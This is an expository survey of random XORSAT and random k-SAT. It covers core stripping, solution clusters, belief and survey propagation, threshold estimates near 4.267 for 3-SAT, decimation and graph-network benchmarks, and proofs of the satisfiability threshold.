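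Mora and Mézard, in *Geometrical organization of solutions to random linear Boolean equations*, calculate the size of the core with a simple kind of message. An equation "holds" a bit if its other two bits are both held by equations elsewhere. Let q be the probability that at least one equation holds a bit when we ignore one of the bit's equations. The number of other equations on the bit is Poisson with mean 3α, and each holds it with probability q². The number that hold it is therefore Poisson with mean λ = 3αq², so

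$$q=1-e^{-3\alpha q^2}$$

Stripping corresponds to starting with q = 1 and applying this formula repeatedly. At α = 0.80 the values sink to 0, so the core is empty. At α = 0.85 they fall through 0.92, 0.89 and 0.86 before settling at 0.82. The change happens at α = 0.8185, where a positive solution first appears.

A bit belongs to the core if at least two equations hold it, so the core has n(1 − (1 + λ)e^(−λ)) bits. An equation belongs to the core if all three of its bits are held without it, so the core has αq³n equations. The two counts are equal at α = 0.917935, and above that density the core has more equations than bits, so some left-hand sides must be combinations of others. At α = 0.95 with n = 1,000, the core has about 673 bits and 695 equations, an excess of 23 before rounding. Each dependent equation contradicts the rest with probability 1/2, so a system with such a core is solvable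 with probability at most 2⁻²³. The average number of solutions is still 2⁵⁰ because each solvable system has at least 2⁷³.

It is harder to prove that a core with fewer equations than bits almost always has a solution, because some of its equations could still depend on each other. Olivier Dubois and Jacques Mandler proved this in 2002 by considering pairs of solutions. If the average number of pairs is close to the square of the average number of solutions, the number of solutions is rarely far from its average, and so is rarely zero. This argument works on the core but not on the full system. *Alternative solutions to diluted p-spin models and XORSAT problems*, by Mézard, Ricci-Tersenghi and Zecchina, explains that small fluctuations in how many of the full system's bits occur in at most one equation cause very large fluctuations in the number of solutions.

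### Counting clusters

Between densities 0.818 and 0.918 the core has many solutions, and any two of them differ in a fixed fraction of all the bits. Each core solution extends to many solutions of the full system, because restoring an equation often brings back two or three bits at once, and several settings of those bits satisfy it. The full solutions that share a core solution form a cluster. The core bits are frozen within a cluster, meaning that they take the same value in all its solutions, and so are some bits outside the core. The fraction of all bits that are frozen is q.

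| Density α | Bits in core | Equations in core | Bits frozen in each cluster | Number of clusters | Solutions in each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.818 | 0.358n | 0.300n | 72% | 2^(0.058n) | 2^(0.123n) |
| 0.850 | 0.511n | 0.468n | 82% | 2^(0.043n) | 2^(0.107n) |
| 0.900 | 0.607n | 0.595n | 87% | 2^(0.012n) | 2^(0.088n) |
| 0.918 | 0.633n | 0.633n | 88% | 2^(0.000n) | 2^(0.082n) |

The number of clusters is 2 raised to the number of core bits minus the number of core equations. Physicists call its logarithm (here in base 2) divided by n the complexity, Σ. All clusters have the same size, because the solutions of a linear system look the same from any one of them, so the number of solutions in each is 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ divided by the number of clusters. Clusters are already numerous when they first appear, and their number falls as the density rises, until none remain. At that point, a single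 cluster would still contain 2^(0.082n) solutions.

*The set of solutions of random XORSAT formulae* (Ibrahimi, Kanoria and colleagues, 2011) proved this picture. Below 0.818, you can get from any solution to any other in steps that each change at most a fixed power of log n bits. Above 0.818, the same is true within each cluster, but moving between clusters requires changing a fixed fraction of the n bits at once. *The solution space geometry of random linear equations* (2011) makes a small correction to the definition of a cluster, which does not affect the complexity. Core solutions can differ only on a few short cycles of bits that flip together, and such solutions belong in the same cluster.

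### Where independence fails

Two randomly chosen bits remain nearly independent up to the threshold. A frozen bit is 0 in half of the clusters and 1 in the other half, and no cluster contains more than a tiny share of the solutions. Coja-Oghlan and Perkins identified this near-independence as the condition for the Bethe formula, and the formula's count of 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ solutions is correct.

Below density 0.818, knowing all the bits of a typical solution at some large distance from a given bit almost never determines that bit. Above 0.818, it determines the bit with probability q, because starting the formula for q at 1 amounts to assuming that the distant bits are known. Non-reconstruction, the weak form of correlation decay described earlier, therefore fails at 0.818, although the estimated number of solutions stays correct at somewhat higher densities.

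The effect of adding one more random equation shows why the estimate eventually goes wrong. With probability q³, all three of the equation's bits are frozen in each cluster. Their sum is then constant within a cluster, so the equation leaves about half of the clusters intact and eliminates the others. Otherwise, at least one bit is free to vary, and the equation halves the number of solutions in every cluster. The total halves in both cases, as BP predicts. But at 0.918 there are hardly any clusters left to eliminate. A new equation then has a 69% chance of involving only frozen bits, and if it contradicts the last remaining cluster, no solutions are left. BP still gives every bit a probability of 1/2, so it halves its estimate again.

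Clustering also limits algorithms that use BP to construct solutions. One such method estimates the probability that a bit is 1, sets it to 1 with that probability and to 0 otherwise, then moves to the next bit. Each bit set constrains the remaining system further, so clusters may appear even if the original system had none. When each equation contains four bits, the original system forms clusters at density 0.772, but Bhatt, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Generating from Discrete Distributions Using Diffusions*, calculate that this method should already fail at 0.5625. They also trained neural networks to estimate a bit from its surroundings, and these did about as well as BP.

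### One-step replica symmetry breaking

The cavity method can be repaired by assuming independence only within clusters, which physicists call replica symmetry breaking (RSB). The one-step version assumes a single level of clusters. It treats distant variables as independent inside each cluster, then applies the cavity method again to count the clusters themselves. (The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass needs many levels, with clusters inside clusters.)

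In XORSAT, the message from an equation to a bit within one cluster is either a required value, 0 or 1, or no requirement. An equation that holds a bit requires 0 in half of the clusters and 1 in the other half. Suppose we add a new bit that K equations hold. Their requirements must agree, which happens in a fraction 2¹⁻ᴷ of the clusters if K is at least 1. The average change in the base-2 logarithm of the number of clusters is therefore the probability that K is at least 1, minus the average of K, or q − 3αq². As in the 2-SAT calculation, we then remove the surplus equations that came with the new bit, here 2α on average. This adds back 2αq³, since each would have halved the number of clusters with probability q³. The complexity is

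$$\Sigma=q-3\alpha q^2+2\alpha q^3$$

This is the Bethe formula again, applied to clusters instead of solutions. It equals the number of core bits minus the number of core equations, divided by n, and it falls to zero at 0.917935. Mézard and his colleagues derived this same threshold by the one-step cavity method and by stripping. They also did a replica-symmetric calculation, which assumes that each required value is the same throughout the system, as if there were only one cluster. It put the threshold at 1.295, which is even further from the true value than 1 is. Survey propagation, the algorithm that grew out of one-step RSB, passes messages about clusters in the same way.

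### Later proofs and other number systems

The same derivation works for equations with more than three bits. With six bits per equation, clusters appear at density 0.637 and solutions disappear at 0.997. Dubois and Mandler wrote that their proof would extend to all such cases, but the calculation turned out to be much harder. Martin Dietzfelbinger and colleagues extended the proof while studying cuckoo hashing, a way of storing data, and Boris Pittel and Gregory Sorkin gave an independent proof of more than 30 pages.

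Coja-Oghlan, Kang and colleagues give a shorter proof in *The k-XORSAT threshold revisited* (2023), starting from the cavity method's reasoning. They set all the right-hand sides to 0, which guarantees a solution, and ask what fraction of bits could be 0 in every solution. They then change the system slightly to remove most short relations between bits, and use messages like those above to show that this fraction must nearly satisfy the equation for q. At α = 0.85 it must be close to either 0 or 0.82. A fraction of 0.82 would leave only about 2^(0.107n) solutions, but n bits and 0.85n equations always leave at least 2^(0.15n), so almost no bits are stuck at 0. It follows that the equations are almost surely linearly independent, and therefore solvable for any right-hand sides.

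The threshold is also the same if the unknowns come from any finite field, a finite number system that allows division by anything except zero. *The satisfiability threshold of random linear equations over finite commutative rings* (Gao and Morrison, 2026) extends the theory to finite commutative rings, number systems where division by a nonzero element can fail. In the whole numbers modulo 4, for example, the equation 2x + 2y + 2z = 1 has no solution by itself, because the left side is always even. If such contradictions can arise within small groups of equations, solutions disappear while the number of equations is still a vanishing fraction of n. Otherwise the threshold is again 0.918, provided the ring is principal, a technical condition that the whole numbers modulo 4 satisfy.

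For non-principal rings, the threshold can change. In one of Gao and Morrison's examples, the ring consists of polynomials in X and Y with X² = Y² = 0. Every coefficient in the equations is X or Y, and every right-hand side is a multiple of XY. Their formula gives a threshold of 0.918 if all coefficients are X, but 1.836 if X and Y are equally common.

### A hidden solution

Now suppose that, instead of using random right-hand sides, someone picks a secret setting of 1,000 bits, chooses 2,000 random triples of bits, and sets each right-hand side so that the secret satisfies the equation. A system with random right-hand sides at this density, α = 2, almost surely has no solution, and the BP estimate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ solutions correctly reflects that. The system built from the secret has at least one solution and usually only a few, which differ mainly in the two or three bits that occur in no equation.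 But BP gives the same estimate for this system and assigns every bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1.

The two kinds of system look the same in any neighbourhood. If a group of equations has linearly independent left-hand sides, and the secret is random, their right-hand sides are as random as in an ordinary system. The systems differ only in sets of equations whose left-hand sides add up to 0. The right-hand sides of such a set always add up to 0 in the built system, but only half the time in an ordinary one. But these sets are spread across the whole system, and BP only combines messages that it treats as independent.

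A small hint does not help BP much. Suppose 2% of the secret bits in a large system of this kind are revealed. An equation determines a bit only if both of its other bits are known, so BP can deduce only about another 0.3%. If 5% are revealed, those deductions lead to more, and BP recovers nearly all the bits. *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2009) describes related problems in which BP finds a hidden solution without any hint once there are enough constraints per variable. In XORSAT, BP cannot do this at any fixed density, because the fraction of bits it can deduce from a small hint shrinks as the square of the fraction revealed.

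Other local methods fail too. In *A ferromagnet with a glass transition*, Franz, Mézard and colleagues simulated an equivalent magnet with 99,999 spins, each in four three-way interactions. They cooled it slowly from a random state, and its energy followed the same curve whether or not there was a hidden state that satisfied every interaction. The final spins agreed with the hidden state no more than chance would predict. In *Entropic barriers as a reason for hardness*, Bellitti, Ricci-Tersenghi and Scardicchio (2021) tried similar slow cooling on 100,000 bits with three equations per bit. It stalled with about 1.8% of the equations still violated.

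Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, finds the hidden solution in at most about n³ steps. It eliminates one bit at a time by adding equations together, however far apart those equations are in the factor graph. It also finds every independent set of equations whose left-hand sides add up to 0. Each such set could serve as an argument to a heuristic estimator of the kind that Christiano and colleagues describe. If the right-hand sides also add up to 0, one equation is redundant and the estimated number of solutions should double. If they add up to 1, the estimate should become 0. The system with 2,000 equations has about 1,002 of these relations, which together raise the estimate from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the correct number, which is only a few. BP's estimate was reasonable for a system with random right-hand sides, but correcting it for a system built to have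 a hidden solution required arguments about the system as a whole.

Such arguments may depend on a special structure. Bellitti and his co-authors note that Gaussian elimination fails if even a tiny fraction of the constraints use "or" instead of addition. It also fails if the hidden setting violates a small fraction of the equations. According to *Spectral Planting and the Hardness of Refuting Cuts, Colorability, and Communities* (2020), the best algorithms then known for telling such a system from a random one needed about n^1.5 equations, far more than the 2n in the example.

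## Random k-SAT: the predicted threshold and the algorithm built on it

Random k-SAT generalizes random 2-SAT to clauses with k variables, such as (x₁ or not x₅ or x₈) for k = 3. When k is 3 or more, nobody knows a fast method that works on every formula, as Gaussian elimination does for linear equations. k-SAT is then NP-complete, so such a method would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

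As physicists weakened the independence assumption, their estimate of the 3-SAT threshold fell from 5.19 to somewhere between 4.6 and 4.7, and then to 4.267, close to the value seen in simulations. The equations behind the last estimate also became an algorithm for finding solutions. It solved formulas with 100,000 variables near the threshold, but it fails far below the threshold when clauses are long.

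### Counting solutions

A given setting of the variables satisfies a random clause of three variables with probability 7/8, so a formula has 2ⁿ(7/8)^(αn) solutions on average. This average falls to 1 at

$$\alpha=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(8/7)}=5.191$$

The probability that a formula has a solution cannot exceed the average number of solutions, so the threshold is at most 5.191. This estimate is too high because, as in 2-SAT, a few formulas with a huge number of solutions inflate the average. With 1,000 variables and 5,000 clauses, the average is about 10¹¹ solutions, but almost no such formula has a solution.

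The replica symmetric estimate instead describes a typical formula. Monasson and Zecchina (1996), in *The Entropy of the K-Satisfiability Problem*, calculated the logarithm of the typical number of solutions as a power series in α. The first-order calculation gives the average again, and so 5.191. The estimated number of solutions reaches 1 at α = 5.014 to second order, 4.859 to fourth order, and 4.750 to eighth order. The steps shrink slowly, and a rough extrapolation puts the limit between 4.6 and 4.7.

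Experiments at the time had found a threshold of 4.17 ± 0.05, so Monasson and Zecchina knew that their estimate was wrong, but their estimate of the number of solutions seemed right. They tried every assignment of the variables in thousands of small formulas, with 12 to 28 variables each, and the number of solutions agreed with the theory. At α = 4.17, the counts and the theory both gave about e^(0.1n) solutions, which is more than 10⁴³ for a thousand variables. They concluded that contradictions appear abruptly and rule out all the solutions together, while there are still many of them.

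Solutions disappear in the same way in XORSAT, where a new equation can eliminate a whole cluster. The replica symmetric calculation leaves this out because it assumes that each new clause thins out a single population of solutions. Monasson and Zecchina found no sign of replica symmetry breaking below the threshold, but they warned that the solutions might have a structure that single-variable probabilities do not show. Their longer paper, *Statistical Mechanics of the Random K-SAT Model*, concludes that replica symmetry does break for k ≥ 3. Physicists then tried to include the effect approximately, and *The random K-satisfiability problem* (Mézard and Zecchina, 2002) lists two threshold estimates from those attempts, 4.48 and 4.396.

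### Surveys of clusters

One-step replica symmetry breaking assumes independence only within clusters. Inside one cluster, every variable of clause a except i may be frozen at a value that fails to satisfy the clause. Variable i must then take the value that satisfies it, a requirement physicists call a warning. In XORSAT, an equation that fixes a bit in one cluster fixes it in every cluster, and only the required value varies. In k-SAT, the same clause can send a warning in some clusters and not in others. The message from a to i is therefore a survey η, the fraction of clusters in which a sends i a warning.

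Survey propagation (SP) computes the surveys on a given formula from one another. Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina (2006), in *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method*, give its update rule, here in different notation:

$$\eta_{a\to i}=\prod_{j\in N(a)\setminus i}\frac{u_j\,(1-v_j)}{u_j+v_j-u_jv_j}$$

For each other variable j in clause a, u is the probability that no other clause warns j to take the value that satisfies a, and v is the probability that no other clause warns it to take the opposite value. If the warnings are assumed to be independent, each probability is a product of factors 1 − η, one for every clause that could send such a warning. Variable j is frozen against a if it receives at least one opposing warning and no helpful one, which has probability u(1 − v). Receiving both kinds would be a contradiction, and no cluster contains one, so the denominator is the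 probability that j does not receive both. For example, let k = 3, and let each of the other two variables in a have one other clause that could send it a helpful warning and one that could send it an opposing warning, all with survey 1/2. Then u = v = 1/2, each fraction is (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, and the new survey is 1/9.

*A New Look at Survey Propagation and its Generalizations* shows that SP is BP applied to partial assignments, in which each variable is 0, 1 or undecided. A cluster corresponds to one partial assignment, in which its frozen variables are set and the others are undecided. SP therefore has BP's usual limitations. It is exact on a tree, but *Survey propagation* (2002) presents it as a heuristic with no guarantee that its messages will converge on a graph with loops.

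It also follows that a Bethe formula can count clusters. Suppose we add a variable to a large random 3-SAT formula, together with its clauses. Let U be the probability that none of these clauses warns the variable to be 1, and V the probability that none warns it to be 0. A fraction U + V − UV of the clusters survives, because the others would contain a contradiction. As in the 2-SAT calculation, we then remove the surplus clauses that came with the variable, 2α on average. Adding one of these clauses by itself eliminates the clusters in which all three of its variables are frozen against it, a fraction w₁w₂w₃, where each w is a fraction like those in the update rule. The complexity, now with natural logarithms, is therefore

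$$\Sigma=E\big[\log(U+V-UV)\big]-2\alpha\,E\big[\log(1-w_1w_2w_3)\big]$$

The averages are over the distribution of surveys in a random formula, which Mertens and colleagues found by population dynamics. For 3-SAT, all the surveys shrink to 0 when α is below 3.93, so SP detects no clusters. Above that density, Σ is positive and falls as clauses are added, reaching zero at α = 4.267, where the last clusters disappear. The one-step theory predicts that this is the satisfiability threshold.

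To locate the zero precisely, Mertens and colleagues used populations of up to a million surveys, and a single run could require more than 10¹⁴ random numbers. They fitted a straight line to Σ at 50 densities near the zero and obtained 4.26675 ± 0.00015. Physicists had earlier published 4.256, but corrected it after finding that the result was sensitive to the type of random number generator (Lundow and Markström, *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT*, 2017).

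### Large clusters and small ones

SP gives every cluster the same weight, however many solutions it contains. Finding where a typical solution lies also requires the sizes of the clusters, which Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues (2007) calculated in *Gibbs states and the set of solutions of random constraint satisfaction problems*. They write the number of clusters with e^(ns) solutions each as e^(nΣ(s)), so clusters of this size contain e^(n(Σ(s)+s)) solutions in total. Most solutions are in clusters whose s maximizes Σ(s) + s, provided that Σ(s) is not negative, since a negative value would mean that there are no clusters of that size.

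In 4-SAT, SP detects clusters from density 8.30, but at first they hold a negligible share of the solutions, and nearly all the rest still form a single connected mass. From 9.38 most solutions belong to exponentially many clusters. At 9.55 the number of clusters of the dominant size stops being exponential, and a few of the largest clusters then hold most of the solutions. Krzakala and colleagues call this change condensation. Smaller clusters remain exponentially numerous until 9.931, where they run out too. (In XORSAT, all clusters have the same size, so condensation happens only at the threshold itself.)

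The BP estimate of the number of solutions should start to go wrong at the condensation threshold. Below it, any fixed number of randomly chosen variables are nearly independent, which is the condition that Coja-Oghlan and Perkins identified. Above it, two randomly chosen solutions have a good chance of lying in the same cluster, so random pairs of variables are correlated, much as in the majority-opinion model. SP can still work there because it gives every cluster equal weight, so the many small clusters outweigh the few large ones.

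| Variables per clause | Average number of solutions falls to 1 | SP detects clusters from | Most solutions in clusters from | Condensation | One-step theory stable from | Predicted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.19 | 3.93 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.15 | 4.267 |
| 4 | 10.74 | 8.30 | 9.38 | 9.55 | 9.08 | 9.931 |
| 5 | 21.83 | 16.12 | 19.16 | 20.80 | 17.8 | 21.117 |

3-SAT is unusual in that clustering and condensation occur at the same ratio of clauses to variables, 3.86. By this account, the replica symmetric count was already slightly wrong at a ratio of 4.17, where Monasson and Zecchina found that it agreed with their enumeration. Their formulas, with 28 variables, were evidently too small to show the difference.

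As k grows, the predicted threshold approaches 2ᵏ ln 2 − 0.85 clauses per variable. A cruder estimate, the point at which the average number of solutions falls to 1, is about 2ᵏ ln 2 − 0.35, so accounting for clusters lowers the estimate by only half a clause per variable.

### Is 4.267 right?

The one-step assumption would be false if the clusters split into smaller clusters. To test for this, Mertens and colleagues slightly changed one survey or occasionally switched a warning on or off, and followed the effect of each disturbance from clause to clause. Small changes to a survey died out at every density up to the threshold, but switched warnings spread through the formula when α was below 4.15. Montanari, Parisi and Ricci-Tersenghi (2003), in *Instability of one-step replica-symmetry-broken phase in satisfiability problems*, place this limit at 4.153.

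The one-step theory is therefore inconsistent just above 3.93, where SP first detects clusters, but consistent at 4.267, where it predicts that the clusters vanish. The same pattern holds for every k from 3 to 7. This supports the predicted thresholds, although it shows only that the one-step assumption is self-consistent there. Opinions still differ about k = 3. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) states that one-step theory is not enough for 3-SAT, which probably needs an unlimited hierarchy of clusters within clusters.

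Lundow and Markström challenged the number directly. They generated random 3-SAT formulas with up to 375 variables, as many as four million for each density, and used a solver that determines with certainty whether a formula has a solution. For each n they estimated the density at which half of the formulas are satisfiable:

| Number of variables | Density at which half are satisfiable |
|---|---|
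| 100 | 4.290 |
| 150 | 4.273 |
| 200 | 4.266 |
| 250 | 4.263 |
| 300 | 4.262 |
| 375 | 4.262 |

If this density never rises again as n grows, the threshold is at most 4.262, and the cavity prediction is too high by at least 0.005. Lundow and Markström suggest that either the numerical solution of the equations is inaccurate or the cavity method fails for small k. They also tested 4-SAT, but only up to 125 variables, and at that size the halfway density was still above the predicted 9.931.

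The argument depends on the halfway density continuing to fall, which nobody has proved, and there is reason for caution. In their data, the range of densities over which formulas go from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable shrank roughly as n^(−0.63). A theorem rules out anything faster than n^(−0.5) for large n, so formulas of this size do not yet show the large-n behaviour. Small formulas can also mislead badly in 2-SAT, where they show that a smooth curve fits the results for 100 to 250 variables well but extrapolates to a threshold of 1.15, when the true value is 1. Still, if 4.267 is right, the halfway density must eventually stop falling and rise, and they know of no natural problem of this type in which it does.

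### Finding solutions by decimation

In 2002 Mézard, Parisi and Zecchina used the surveys to solve individual formulas with a procedure called decimation. It runs SP until the surveys settle, then calculates for each variable the fraction of clusters in which it is frozen at 1 and the fraction in which it is frozen at 0. It picks the variable for which these fractions differ most and sets it to the more common value. It then deletes every clause that this satisfies and removes the variable from its other clauses. If a clause now has only one variable left, the procedure sets that variable to satisfy the clause. It then runs SP again on the smaller formula.

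A run fails if it reaches a contradiction. If it goes well, all the surveys eventually fall to 0, which means that SP no longer finds any frozen variables, and the remaining formula should be easy. Skenderi and colleagues pass this formula to WalkSAT, a simple local search. They also save time by setting 0.125% of the variables, instead of just one variable, between runs of SP.

Zecchina and Perrupato report that in 2002 decimation solved every hard 3-SAT benchmark that computer scientists had published, each with 2,000 variables. It also solved random formulas with 100,000 variables at densities up to about 4.2. Greedy searches, which accept only changes that reduce the number of violated clauses, usually get stuck at these densities.

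Plain decimation never changes a variable once it is set. *A backtracking survey propagation algorithm for K-satisfiability* (2003) introduced a variant that changes some of the earlier settings during the run, and Zecchina and Perrupato note that this improves the results.

BP can guide decimation too. Krzakala and colleagues tried this on 4-SAT, repeatedly choosing the most biased variable and setting it at random with the probabilities BP gave. If those probabilities were always correct, the result would be a uniformly random solution. The method found a solution in about 40% of runs at density 9.5, did about as well at 9.0, and failed at 9.7. The condensation threshold is 9.55, so BP stopped working roughly where, according to the theory, its independence assumption stops holding.

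### Long clauses

All these experiments used short clauses. For large k, the threshold is close to 2ᵏ ln 2 clauses per variable, but according to *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (2014), the best algorithm with a proven guarantee finds solutions only up to the order of (2ᵏ/k) ln k. Zecchina and Perrupato give the same expression for the limit of the best known algorithms, with or without a guarantee. With twenty variables per clause, these formulas give about 727,000 for the threshold and 157,000 for the algorithms.

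Because SP did so well on 3-SAT, researchers conjectured that it would find solutions up to the threshold. Lundow and Markström recount that mathematicians have since disproved this for both BP-guided and SP-guided decimation. Amin Coja-Oghlan proved that the BP version fails for large k above some constant times 2ᵏ/k. Samuel Hetterich proved that the basic SP version fails just above (2ᵏ/k) ln k. Neither theorem applies to 3-SAT or to versions that backtrack.

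One plausible reason is that decimation changes the kind of formula it is working on. A cruder algorithm that picked variables at random and set each by a coin toss would leave clauses of various lengths that were otherwise still random, so one could repeat the cavity calculation for them. SP instead chooses each variable based on the surrounding clauses, many steps out. After thousands of such choices, the remaining clauses depend on all the earlier surveys, so the formula is no longer the random one that the equations describe, and new messages arriving at a variable may no longer be independent. As Lundow and Markström summarise it, Coja-Oghlan's explanation is partly that the cavity method makes too simple an assumption about correlations near the threshold.

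Even exact probabilities might not make the method work, because they can become harder to compute as variables are set. As in XORSAT, setting some variables can cause the remaining solutions to form clusters.

Decimation is also far less tolerant of errors than the threshold calculation. An estimate of the threshold averages over many variables, so small errors hardly matter, but a decimation run fails as soon as one choice rules out every remaining solution. If each of 100,000 choices had a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, only about one run in 22,000 would succeed.

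### Barriers for other algorithms

Other algorithms also fail near (2ᵏ/k) ln k, which suggests that the cause is not specific to decimation. Krzakala and colleagues' formula for the clustering point has the same leading term for large k. Clustering by itself does not prevent success, since SP solves 3-SAT formulas well above 3.93. Researchers have therefore conjectured that solutions are hard to find when they lie in clusters with frozen variables, where an algorithm must get a large set of values exactly right. If so, an efficient algorithm needs clusters without frozen variables, even if these contain only a tiny share of all solutions. Zecchina and Perrupato add that such clusters do not guarantee success.

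The overlap gap property has led to proofs. The overlap of two solutions is the fraction of variables on which they agree, and there is a gap if no two solutions have an overlap in some middle range. An algorithm is stable if replacing one clause changes only a small part of its output. Suppose a stable algorithm is run on a random formula, and then run again each time a clause is replaced, until all the clauses are new. Its output changes in small steps and ends up agreeing with the original output on only about half of the variables, so at some point the overlap between the two must have been in the middle range. If the gap also holds for solutions of any two formulas in the sequence, the algorithm cannot have solved them all.

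In 2021, Guy Bresler and Brice Huang used a version of this argument that compares many solutions at once. They considered algorithms that compute each variable's value from a low-degree polynomial in the bits that describe the formula. This class includes BP and SP decimation with few message rounds. They proved that for large k, all such algorithms fail above about 4.9 × (2ᵏ/k) ln k. The best known algorithm succeeds up to about (2ᵏ/k) ln k, so the two bounds for this class differ by a factor of about five.

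The result does not rule out algorithms that are not stable. XORSAT solutions also lie in well-separated clusters, yet Gaussian elimination finds them. The argument does not apply to Gaussian elimination because changing the right-hand side of a single equation can change a fixed fraction of the bits in its answer.

### Graph neural networks on the same formulas

Like BP, a graph neural network passes messages along a graph, but it learns its update rule from examples. Several groups have trained such networks to solve satisfiability problems, and some have reported that their networks outperform older methods. Skenderi and colleagues found that most of these comparisons used the easier cases, 3-SAT or three-colouring, and built a benchmark that includes 4-SAT and five-colouring.

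The satisfiability experiments used two networks, NeuroSAT and QuerySAT. NeuroSAT keeps a list of numbers for each clause, each variable and each variable's negation, and updates these lists in rounds. QuerySAT also produces a setting of the variables in each round and receives a measure of how far that setting is from satisfying the clauses. The training set contained 168,000 3-SAT formulas and 84,000 4-SAT formulas, with 16 to 256 variables each. NeuroSAT did much better when trained to satisfy clauses than when trained to imitate a conventional solver's solutions.

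The older methods were SP with decimation and two kinds of random search. Simulated annealing proposes flipping randomly chosen variables, and becomes steadily less likely to accept a flip that increases the number of violated clauses. Focused Metropolis search proposes flipping only variables in currently violated clauses. It always accepts a flip that reduces the number of violated clauses, and sometimes accepts one that increases it.

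On test formulas with up to 256 variables, QuerySAT solved 92% of the satisfiable 3-SAT formulas and 67% of the 4-SAT ones. NeuroSAT solved 84% and 48%, while focused Metropolis search solved nearly 100% and 95%. These percentages may slightly overstate how well focused Metropolis search performs, because Skenderi and colleagues counted a formula as satisfiable only if at least one of their methods had solved it, and most of those solutions came from extra-long runs of focused Metropolis search.

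They also compared success rates at different formula sizes to estimate the density up to which each method would keep working on very large formulas. The last column gives the average time for 4-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables at density 9.4.

| Method | Limit for 3-SAT (threshold 4.267) | Limit for 4-SAT (threshold 9.931) | Seconds per 4-SAT formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 3.8 | 8.1 or less | 25 |
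| QuerySAT | 4.1 | 9.1 | 323 |
| Simulated annealing | 4.1 | 9.5 | 13 |
| SP with decimation | 4.2 | 9.7 | 3 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 4.2 | 9.8 | 4 |

The networks got worse as formulas grew beyond the sizes they had trained on, while SP on 4-SAT got better, as expected of a method that relies on loops being long. The ranking was similar for graph colouring. With five colours, the predicted threshold is an average of 13.67 neighbours per node. Focused Metropolis search worked up to 13.0, and the best network up to 11.4 at most.

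The overlap gap does not explain the networks' poor results, because the proven limits apply to networks whose number of message rounds stays fixed as the graph grows, and Skenderi and colleagues let that number grow to twice the number of variables. SP's lead over the networks did not come from an accurate estimate of the clusters either. Focused Metropolis search, which only counts violated clauses and estimates nothing about the set of solutions, matched SP on 3-SAT and did slightly better on 4-SAT.

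## Random k-SAT: what has been proved

The prediction that the 3-SAT threshold is 4.267 contains two claims, that a threshold exists and that it lies at this density. A threshold exists if there is a fixed density below which almost all large formulas have solutions and above which almost none do. In 2014, mathematicians proved the corresponding claims for very long clauses. In 2026, mathematicians proved that a threshold exists for every k ≥ 3 and is never above the predicted value, though for k = 3 it could still be below 4.267.

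### A sharp transition that might drift

Ehud Friedgut proved in 1999 that the transition is sharp. For each k ≥ 3 and each n there is a density αₖ(n) such that, as n grows, formulas any fixed percentage below it almost surely have a solution and formulas any fixed percentage above it almost surely have none. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, explains that the densities at which 90% and 10% of formulas are satisfiable become arbitrarily close, but their location may still depend on n. Friedgut's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a 3-SAT transition that keeps moving back and forth between 4.2 and 4.3 as n grows.

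The theorem still made lower bounds on the threshold easier to prove. If formulas at some density have solutions with probability at least 1%, however large n is, then formulas at any lower density almost surely have solutions. So a proof only has to show that the probability of a solution at a given density does not shrink to zero as n grows.

### Why counting solutions fails

The usual tool for this is the second moment method. If Z is the number of solutions, then

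$$P(Z>0)\;\ge\;\frac{E[Z]^2}{E[Z^2]}$$

Here E[Z²] is the average number of pairs of solutions. If Z is usually close to its average, the right-hand side is close to 1. If a few formulas have a huge number of solutions, they inflate E[Z²] much more than E[Z]², and the bound becomes useless.

In random 3-SAT, E[Z²] is exponentially larger than E[Z]² at every density, where Z is the number of solutions. Two settings that agree on a fraction a of the variables both satisfy a random clause with probability 3/4 + a³/8. At a = 1/2 this equals (7/8)², as if the two events were independent. Most pairs of settings have a near 1/2, but the probability rises with a, so the typical pair of solutions agrees on more than half of the variables. At density 4, the largest contribution to E[Z²] comes from a = 0.73, and E[Z²] is about e^(0.059n) times E[Z]², where n is the number of variables. For 1,000 variables,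 the second-moment method gives a lower bound of only about 10⁻²⁶ on the probability that a solution exists, although nearly every such formula has one.

Solutions agree too often because some variables appear more often plain than negated, or the reverse. Giving such a variable the value that makes its more common form true satisfies more clauses, so it has that value in most solutions. Formulas with many such variables also have far more solutions than others. Random linear equations present a similar difficulty, which Dubois and Mandler avoided by counting only the solutions of the core.

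Coja-Oghlan and Panagiotou (2013), in *The asymptotic k-SAT threshold*, overcame enough of this variation to prove that for large k the threshold is

$$2^k\ln 2-\frac{1+\ln 2}{2}+\varepsilon_k$$

where εₖ tends to 0 as k grows. The constant (1 + ln 2)/2 is the 0.85 in the one-step cavity prediction. According to a review of *The asymptotic k-SAT threshold*, the bound on εₖ shrinks exponentially with k. For any particular k, however, αₖ(n) could still drift inside a small interval.

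### Counting clusters instead

In *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved that there is a constant k₀ such that, for every k ≥ k₀, the satisfiability threshold exists and equals the one-step prediction.

To prove that solutions exist below this density, Ding, Sly and Sun apply the second moment method to clusters of solutions. Near the threshold, a few large clusters hold most of the solutions, and their sizes vary greatly from one formula to another. Ding, Sly and Sun count each cluster once, as survey propagation (SP) does, so this variation does not affect the count. The number of clusters still depends on how often each variable occurs and with which signs. They therefore fix how many variables have each possible kind of neighbourhood, out to some distance, and average only over formulas that match. As they increase the distance,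 the average number of clusters approaches the typical number that SP predicts.

They then need the average number of pairs of clusters, which requires finding the joint pattern of two clusters that contributes most. This maximisation has a very large number of dimensions because each kind of neighbourhood has its own unknowns. They reduce it to analysing tree recursions similar to the message equations of the cavity method. The largest contribution comes from pairs of clusters that are essentially unrelated, so the number of clusters is rarely far from its average.

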